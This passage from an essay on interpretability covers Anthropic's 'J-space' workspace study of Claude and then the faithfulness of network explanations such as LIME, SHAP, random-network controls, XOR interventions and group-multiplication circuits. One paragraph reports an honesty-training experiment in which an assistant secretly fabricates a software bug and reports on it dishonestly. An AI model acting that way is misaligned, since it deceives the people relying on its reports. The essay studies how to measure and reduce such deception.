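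Without the theory, it is much harder to imagine anyone comparing how Claude uses information with how it reports it. Gurnee and others had already studied how Claude keeps track of line length. The theory gave them a reason to ask whether Claude could break a line correctly while the count stayed out of J-space, and whether asking Claude about the count would bring it into J-space.

The clearest contribution came from Dehaene and Naccache, who read the study while it was still being revised. In their first draft, they objected that the study had not shown ignition. They proposed gradually increasing the strength of a stimulus to see whether J-space switched on suddenly, and giving Claude two tasks at once to see whether the tasks interfered with each other. They report that the study changed partly in response to their queries, and the published version includes both kinds of experiment.

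To test for ignition, Gurnee and colleagues filled the blank in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a blend of the inputs for two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they settled on one country or the other, and when the blend was even, the choice varied from sentence to sentence. This resembles ignition, but the activations outside J-space also settled on one country, slightly later and less sharply. Another group had already found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of networks, so the result could have been found without the theory. In the double task, the answer to a sum appeared in J-space 95 per cent of the time, but this fell to 72 per cent when the model also had to think about a second subject. Two subjects without a sum hardly interfered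 with each other.

The idea also led to a new way of training. If Claude reasons with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say if asked should change how it behaves when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on a good answer to the question. They then tested it without the questions. In one test, where an assistant had to report on a software bug that it had secretly made up, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 directions for words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

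This prediction was risky, and it gave the researchers some control over the network. A simpler idea, that training a model to write about honesty makes it more honest, would also predict the improvement, but that idea alone would not predict that removing those directions would undo most of it. In a second test, of deception in role play, removing them undid only about half of the improvement.

### If the theory is false of brains

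None of these measurements depends on how human brains work, so Claude would still answer 6 instead of 8 even if neuroscientists abandoned the workspace theory. The predictions that failed in the Cogitate study concerned the prefrontal cortex and what happens when a picture disappears, and neither has an obvious counterpart in a language model.

This case comes closer than the historical ones to a theory that is useful whether or not it is true, but only if "true" means true of brains. The search also depended on the claim that the information Claude can report is the information it uses for flexible reasoning. If that had been false, the swaps would have changed Claude's reports without changing its reasoning. For predictions based on a borrowed pattern to succeed, the pattern has to hold at least roughly in the new field, even if it does not hold in the field it came from.

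So it matters more whether the findings hold for other networks. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on a model whose parameters are public. His response appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code, so others can check the rest.

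Dehaene and Naccache call the study a landmark in consciousness research because it provides a version of their theory that people can test in detail. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems may arrive at this kind of organisation because it is useful. That would make it a little more plausible that evolution arrived at it too. But Claude learned from human writing, so it is not an independent case in the way a second evolved brain would be.

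The study was also a weak test of the theory as an account of brains, because supporters could have explained the absence of a workspace in Claude by saying that Claude isn't conscious. Supporters treat several of the differences found in a similar way. In the brain, signals loop back and sustain the contents of the workspace, whereas in a language model they pass through the layers once for each word. Dehaene and Naccache call this a key difference, but suggest that the sequence of layers may do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues also relate their findings to three rival theories of consciousness, and reinterpret one that otherwise seems to rule out such networks altogether. Because the results can be fitted to so many theories, they don't give much support to any one of them.

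### Words that bring conclusions with them

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They say Claude lacks parts of the architecture the theory describes, such as clearly separate specialised processes. Even so, Bergmann reports that people on both sides of the debate often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious.

The word "workspace" makes it easy to move from the experiments to the conclusion that Claude is conscious. Dehaene and Naccache describe the swaps as an experiment in which researchers "swap conscious contents". In their theory, the contents of a workspace are conscious, so anyone who accepts both the theory and the word "workspace" has already accepted that Claude is conscious in their sense. The experiments support the claim that J-space does some of the same jobs as a workspace. The further claim that Claude is conscious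 comes entirely from the theory, so here it matters a great deal whether the theory is true.

Other terms can mislead in smaller ways. Anthropic's summary for general readers states that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" without J-space, which is too broad. In the study, Claude lost much of its ability to work through intermediate steps without writing them down, but it held up much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once.

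In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed part of J-space, and Claude's language became flat and mechanical. The same thing happened when Claude described another person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. J-space seems to help Claude write about experience, whether the experience is attributed to Claude or to someone else, so the flat narration does not show that the researchers had removed an experience Claude was having.

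The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* criticizes J-space as an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. It also argues that experiments on language models are hard to control, and that earlier results which Anthropic called introspection have less humanlike explanations. Gurnee and colleagues do not offer J-space as a measure of consciousness, so the first criticism does not apply to their claims, but it does apply to readers who use J-space that way. If we judge what Claude is conscious of by what it can report, and define J-space by what Claude can report, J-space will match our judgments whether or not Claude is conscious of anything.

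A supporter of integrated information theory could accept every number in the study and still deny that Claude is conscious, because in that theory consciousness depends on the computer's physical wiring, not the program it runs.

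## When an explanation fits a network's behaviour but not its workings

Gurnee and colleagues tested their account of Claude by changing its activations and checking whether its answers changed as they expected. Researchers test most explanations of neural networks in some similar way. But an explanation can pass such a test without being faithful. A faithful explanation matches both the network's outputs and the computation that produces them. A successful prediction reveals less about that computation when many wrong explanations would have made the same prediction.

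### Simple substitutes for complicated functions

Some researchers explain a network by fitting a simple formula to its behaviour, without looking inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a popular method of this kind, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME explains one decision at a time and works on any classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories).

LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for example by deleting words from a document, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then looks for the simple formula g that minimises

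L = Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for the altered copy z, and g(z) is the formula's output. The weight π(z) is larger for copies that resemble the original input, so the formula has to be accurate near that input but may be badly wrong elsewhere. The formula is usually a weighted sum of a few words or image regions, and its largest weights indicate what mattered most to the decision.

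We can see what this leaves out more easily when we already understand the complicated function. Suppose f = x₁ × x₂ and the altered copies differ only slightly from the original. Near (3, 1), adding a little to x₁ raises the product by the same amount, while adding a little to x₂ raises it by three times as much. The best linear substitute there is x₁ + 3x₂ − 3, with weights of 1 and 3. Near (1, 3) it is 3x₁ + x₂ − 3, with the weights reversed.

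| Input | True product | Substitute fitted near (3, 1) | Substitute fitted near (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| (3.1, 1.1) | 3.41 | 3.40 | 7.40 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Each substitute is very accurate near the input it was made for, but neither multiplies the two inputs together. Either one alone would give someone the wrong idea about which input matters more in general. A person who compared them might notice that each input's weight equals the value of the other input, which strongly suggests that the function is a product.

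That hint doesn't show how the network calculates the product. The network could multiply the numbers directly, add their logarithms, or use the identity x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4, which for (3, 1) gives (16 − 4)/4 = 3. All three methods give the same output for every pair of positive numbers, so LIME would produce the same weights. A researcher who looked only at inputs and outputs could not tell which method the network used.

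People often don't need to know a network's inner workings. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw the parts of each image that LIME picked out, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students learned from the explanation what to worry about, but not how the classifier recognised snow.

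### Must such explanations be wrong?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that "explanations must be wrong" if they come from a simpler model that imitates the black box. If the simpler model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. So a simpler model that is needed only to explain the black box must disagree with it on some inputs. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user can't tell which.

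Rudin's more serious objection applies even if the outputs match perfectly. Suppose a program predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a substitute based on race could predict the program's outputs quite well. Someone relying on the substitute would then conclude that the program made a prediction because the person is black, although the program had no information about race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake in its analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts use. She would rather replace such programs than explain them, and says that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does.

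Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out the objection as an argument:

1. The substitute computes a different function from the original.
2. Its outputs do not match the original's perfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't provide much understanding.
4. So these explanations don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the ideal gas law has both faults and still helps people to understand gases. He compares LIME with idealised models in science. LIME's formulas are simple enough to follow, and they give unimportant features a weight of zero, much as the gas law ignores forces between molecules. They also focus on the patterns people care about, such as which small change in income would have got someone a loan. He says these signs are only evidence that a falsehood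 is a useful idealisation, and that the formula must also predict well.

This is a good reply to the claim that a false explanation can't help anyone. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, whereas people who use LIME often don't know when its formulas fail. Sullivan (2024) therefore asks in *SIDEs* whether methods like LIME succeed as idealisations or merely resemble them. Fleisher applies to LIME a view of idealisation on which a model may distort only what makes no difference. Sullivan suggests testing this by removing every feature that the substitute model treats as irrelevant and checking whether the original model still makes the same decision.

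Sullivan knew of no experiment that had done this, but she cites other evidence against the methods. In one comparison, the best of them agreed with the original classifier only about 85 per cent of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, another method for scoring features. She concludes that the leading methods often fail as idealisations. This is compatible with Fleisher's main claim, since he argued only that there is no objection in principle and conceded that successful uses may be rare.

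One of his concessions is that LIME and SHAP often disagree about which features matter. The multiplication example shows how methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a researcher sets inputs to zero instead of changing them slightly. Removing either input makes the product zero, so a linear formula fitted to these results gives both inputs a weight of 1.5, at both (3, 1) and (1, 3). This is correct, but it answers a question about removing inputs rather than changing them slightly. Other disagreements are harder to justify. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's results are uncertain partly because they depend on which altered copies it samples. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) says that SHAP can also pick out different features when run twice on the same decision with different random numbers.

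Rudin and Fleisher disagree less than they seem to. Rudin writes about decisions such as bail and parole, where a wrong explanation could deprive someone of their freedom. Fleisher agrees that a person who is refused a loan is owed the true reason for it. Neither point is an objection to a programmer using LIME to look for mistakes in a classifier if she checks each suggestion, because one false lead in ten would do very little harm.

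### From the network to the world

Scientists also use explanations of networks to learn about whatever the networks predict. They might train a network to detect a disease, find out which features it relies on, and conclude that those features are signs of the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) distinguishes a strong reading of such results, on which they show how the disease actually works, from a weak reading, on which they are only how-possibly explanations, showing how it could work.

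Oh and Jin argue that the strong reading fails even if the network's predictions are perfect and the explanation describes the network correctly. One of their examples is a study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right in the image. Tests confirmed this, since swapping a marker changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers differed because the positive and negative images came from different sources, not because of disease. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

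The problem showed up at the new hospitals only because their markers did not match the diagnosis. If an irrelevant feature accompanied the disease in every hospital that anyone could test, a network that used that feature would score as well as one that used real symptoms, and ordinary tests could not distinguish the two.

Oh and Jin discuss claims about diseases and other phenomena, but similar reasoning applies to claims about a network's workings. A formula that matches a network's outputs might calculate them quite differently from the network, just as a network might match a doctor's diagnoses without using the symptoms. Researchers can also intervene on a network's parts, but more than one explanation may still fit the results.

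Oh and Jin say that even the weak reading requires evidence from outside the explanation, because nothing in the explanation distinguishes a promising feature from an accidental one. This matters less for a "model for", which only has to suggest what to test next, as long as someone runs the test.

### More than one mechanism

A very small network shows why interventions help. It takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 only when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR function). Its two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output is h₁ − 2h₂.

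| A | B | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Alice thinks h₁ detects whether at least one input is 1, h₂ detects whether both are, and the network outputs 1 when only h₁ is active. Bob thinks h₁ already contains the answer, where 1 means yes and 0 or 2 means no. Both accounts fit every row. To decide between them, we can run the network on (0, 1) but replace h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 2. Alice predicts the answer will still be yes, and Bob predicts it will change to no. The output is 2 − 0 = 2, so if we count anything above a half as yes, the answer is still yes, as Alice predicted.

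In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether tests like this always leave a single explanation. They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to check every possible explanation. They tested both main strategies that researchers use.

One strategy is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what the circuit's parts do. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that computed XOR without error, and they could interpret each circuit's neurons in several ways. The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and look for its intermediate steps in the activations. Researchers test the match by copying activations from one run into another, as we did with h₁, and measuring how often the output changes as the algorithm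 predicts, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tested only two XOR algorithms on this network. Both got a perfect score, and each matched the network in more than one place.

Méloux and colleagues compared explanations that had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, so Potochnik's observation that different questions call for different models does not explain their result. A better reply is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong algorithm has few chances to fail. A network that handles many more inputs can be tested in many more ways, but it also has many more parts in which a researcher could find a match, and nobody can check them all.

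Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This works as long as people use the explanation only in situations like those where they tested it. Two explanations that give the same predictions for every intervention tried so far may still give different predictions about what will happen after more training, and then it matters which one is right.

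### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers who look for an algorithm in a network need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps. Most use linear maps, because they expect features to be directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map need not be linear, a sufficiently flexible one can match any network to any algorithm under assumptions they consider reasonable.

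A flexible enough map from a network's internal states to an explanatory model can itself perform the computation that a researcher attributes to the network. Similarly, a large enough codebook can translate a page of random letters into a speech from *Hamlet*, because the speech is in the codebook rather than in the letters.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with networks whose parameters were still random. In one experiment, nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent. In another, they reached 100 per cent on random language models, for a task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The random models could not do the task, so they can't have contained a working algorithm for it.

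The result shows how much studies that use linear maps depend on the linear model of features, though it does not discredit them. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss anything a network represents in another form, but with no limit on the map they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and offer no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

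A researcher can at least use the same map on a random network and see how much worse it does. When Kenneth Li and his colleagues did this in their study of Othello, their nonlinear probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong in a random network but fewer than 2 per cent in the trained one, so most of its success came from what the network had learned.

### Plausible features in random networks

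Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few candidate features, did much worse on a test of this kind. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained these autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted the feature's activity on new text. In many settings, random and trained networks had similar scores, both for these predictions and for how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt the activations.

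Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it. The word "rabbit" enters a network as the same list of numbers each time, and a network with random weights scrambles that list the same way each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds to "rabbit" in a network that has learned nothing about rabbits. A description of that feature would be accurate, but it would describe the text rather than anything the network does with it.

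Heap and colleagues found signs that features are more abstract in trained networks than in random ones, a difference the usual scores don't measure. They do not conclude that the trained networks' features are meaningless. Evidence from interventions is also harder to dismiss. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the feature for "rabbit", Claude ended its line with a different rhyme, whereas a random network can't write rhymes at all. But the study by Heap and colleagues gives reason not to treat a long list of sensible labels as evidence that someone has found the parts a network computes with.

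Julius Adebayo and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2018 with saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. When they replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, some methods still produced much the same maps. These methods mostly picked out edges, which look convincing because people expect a classifier to rely on an object's edges.

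### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists face a version of this problem too. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Engineers designed the chip, so they know how it works at every level. Jonas and Kording simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and reported the work in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

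Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording likewise removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. Each of these performs a tiny operation, perhaps as part of a circuit that adds numbers, and only one game happened to need that operation. Calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore misdescribe what it does.

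The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game depended on, so the mistake would be in how a transistor's role was described. Researchers could easily make the same mistake if they ablate part of a language model and name that part after the task the model then does worse. Other methods, including a search for patterns in the activity of all the transistors together, detected some real signals, such as the chip's clock. But they did not reveal how the chip processes information, and nobody would have known which patterns were important without already knowing what the engineers knew about the chip.

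A brain is not much like a microprocessor, and its parts may be more specialised. Three games are a narrow sample of what a chip can do. With a thousand programs to compare, a researcher would soon have found other uses for the transistor that seemed to serve only Donkey Kong.

### Three explanations of the same networks

Research on one mathematical task is more encouraging. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Because they combine in this way, the shuffles form what mathematicians call a group, named S5. Several teams trained small networks to identify the result of combining two members of a group. They represented each shuffle as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about the cards or their positions.

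Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks use representations, a term from mathematics for ways of turning each member of a group into a matrix (a grid of numbers). The matrices are chosen so that multiplying the ones for two shuffles gives the matrix for their combination. In this account, the network turns its inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

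tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Chughtai and colleagues found patterns in the networks' weights and outputs that fitted this account, and used ablations to confirm it.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, came to a different conclusion after studying networks trained on the shuffles of five cards (S5) and of six. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which are equal-sized subsets of a group. For example, the 24 shuffles of five cards that move a card from place 1 to place 3 form a coset. If one shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place 4, and the next moves it from place 4 to place 3, the combination moves it from place 1 to place 3. By combining enough such facts, a network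 can identify the right shuffle without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues also supported their account with interventions.

The two accounts disagree about what the network does, but much of the same evidence fits both. To see why, imagine five arrows of length 1, one for each place in the pack, that point to the corners of a regular shape in four dimensions. Each shuffle has a matrix that rearranges the arrows as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Suppose a neuron applies this matrix to arrow 1 and measures the overlap between the result and arrow 3. The overlap is 1 for the 24 shuffles that move a card from place 1 to place 3, and −0.25 for the other 96. This neuron uses a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues would expect, and also detects a coset.

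Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, found that the networks do use sets of vectors like these, which a group's matrices only rearrange among themselves. They offered this as a more complete account and a step towards unifying the earlier ones. They tested it by turning it into a proof about a network's accuracy.

The proof treats a real network as the ideal network in the explanation plus some error. If the ideal network scores the right answer above the others by a margin too wide for the error to overcome, the real network must also give the right answer. An explanation that misses something important leaves a large error, so the proof guarantees little or nothing. For S5, running a network on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs gives its accuracy. The proof took about a third as long and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for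 45 per cent of the networks. When Wu and colleagues used only the earlier explanations, they could not prove anything useful.

This is a much stricter test than an ablation, but it doesn't show why the guarantee was weak for the other 55 per cent of networks. They may work differently, or the proof may have been too conservative. A successful proof also doesn't show that the explanation is the only possible one, since another might yield an equally good guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think highly of such proofs, but Jaburi helped to write this one.

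The explanation by Chughtai and colleagues was incomplete at best, but it helped the later researchers. They learned from it which patterns to look for in the weights, and it was specific enough for Stander and colleagues to disagree with. Wu and colleagues kept the representations and changed the account of how the neurons use them. They had localised the original explanation's error, in Wimsatt's sense, which was possible because much of it was right. The later studies may not have needed that explanation, however, because representations and cosets are both standard tools for studying groups, and a team that started with cosets might have reached the same result.

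### Tests that wrong explanations would fail

Random networks are a good control for claims about what a network has learned, but a different control is needed to avoid another common mistake, which is crediting a sophisticated method with something that a simple one does nearly as well. Ribeiro and colleagues had people choose the better of two text classifiers after reading explanations of their decisions. Some saw explanations from LIME, and others saw words picked by a simple procedure that keeps deleting the most influential word until the decision changes. LIME's explanations were more helpful, but most people chose correctly with either. The experiment therefore supports showing people influential words more strongly than it supports using LIME to find them.

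Researchers can check an explanation directly when they already know how the system works. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that could use at most ten words for any decision, and LIME found more than 90 per cent of the words they used. For language models, David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind in 2023 released Tracr, a tool that turns a short human-written program into the parameters of a network. A method that can't recover the program from such a network is unlikely to do better on Claude, but one that can may still fail on Claude, because these networks are much tidier than trained ones.

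Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, think it is a good sign when several methods agree on an explanation, for the reason Levins gave when he looked for results that hold in several false models. But they warn that all the methods may be wrong in the same way. LIME and SHAP, for instance, both explain a decision by adding up contributions from separate features, so they could agree and still miss the fact that a network multiplies features. Schuster and Boge therefore want researchers to show first that each method gives consistent results on its own when they vary how they apply it.

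An explanation may also be right about one network but wrong about another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, networks trained on the same mathematical group ended up using different representations. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared language models of four sizes, each trained from nine random starting points, and looked for attention heads that attend mostly to the previous token (a word or word fragment). These heads tended to appear at about the same stage of training, after roughly two billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. A researcher could reasonably expect to find such a head in a new model of this type, but not in a particular place.

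Researchers can also fool themselves by adjusting an explanation until it fits the results. To prevent this, they can write down beforehand what they expect an intervention to do and what result would count against their explanation. They will learn most from an intervention when rival explanations predict different outcomes. Changing h₁ in the XOR network settled the disagreement between Alice and Bob, which running more ordinary inputs would never have done. A formal proof also guards against adjusting the explanation, because it has to be written out in full before anyone can apply it. Wu and colleagues applied their proof to every network they had trained for the task, so they could report how often it failed.
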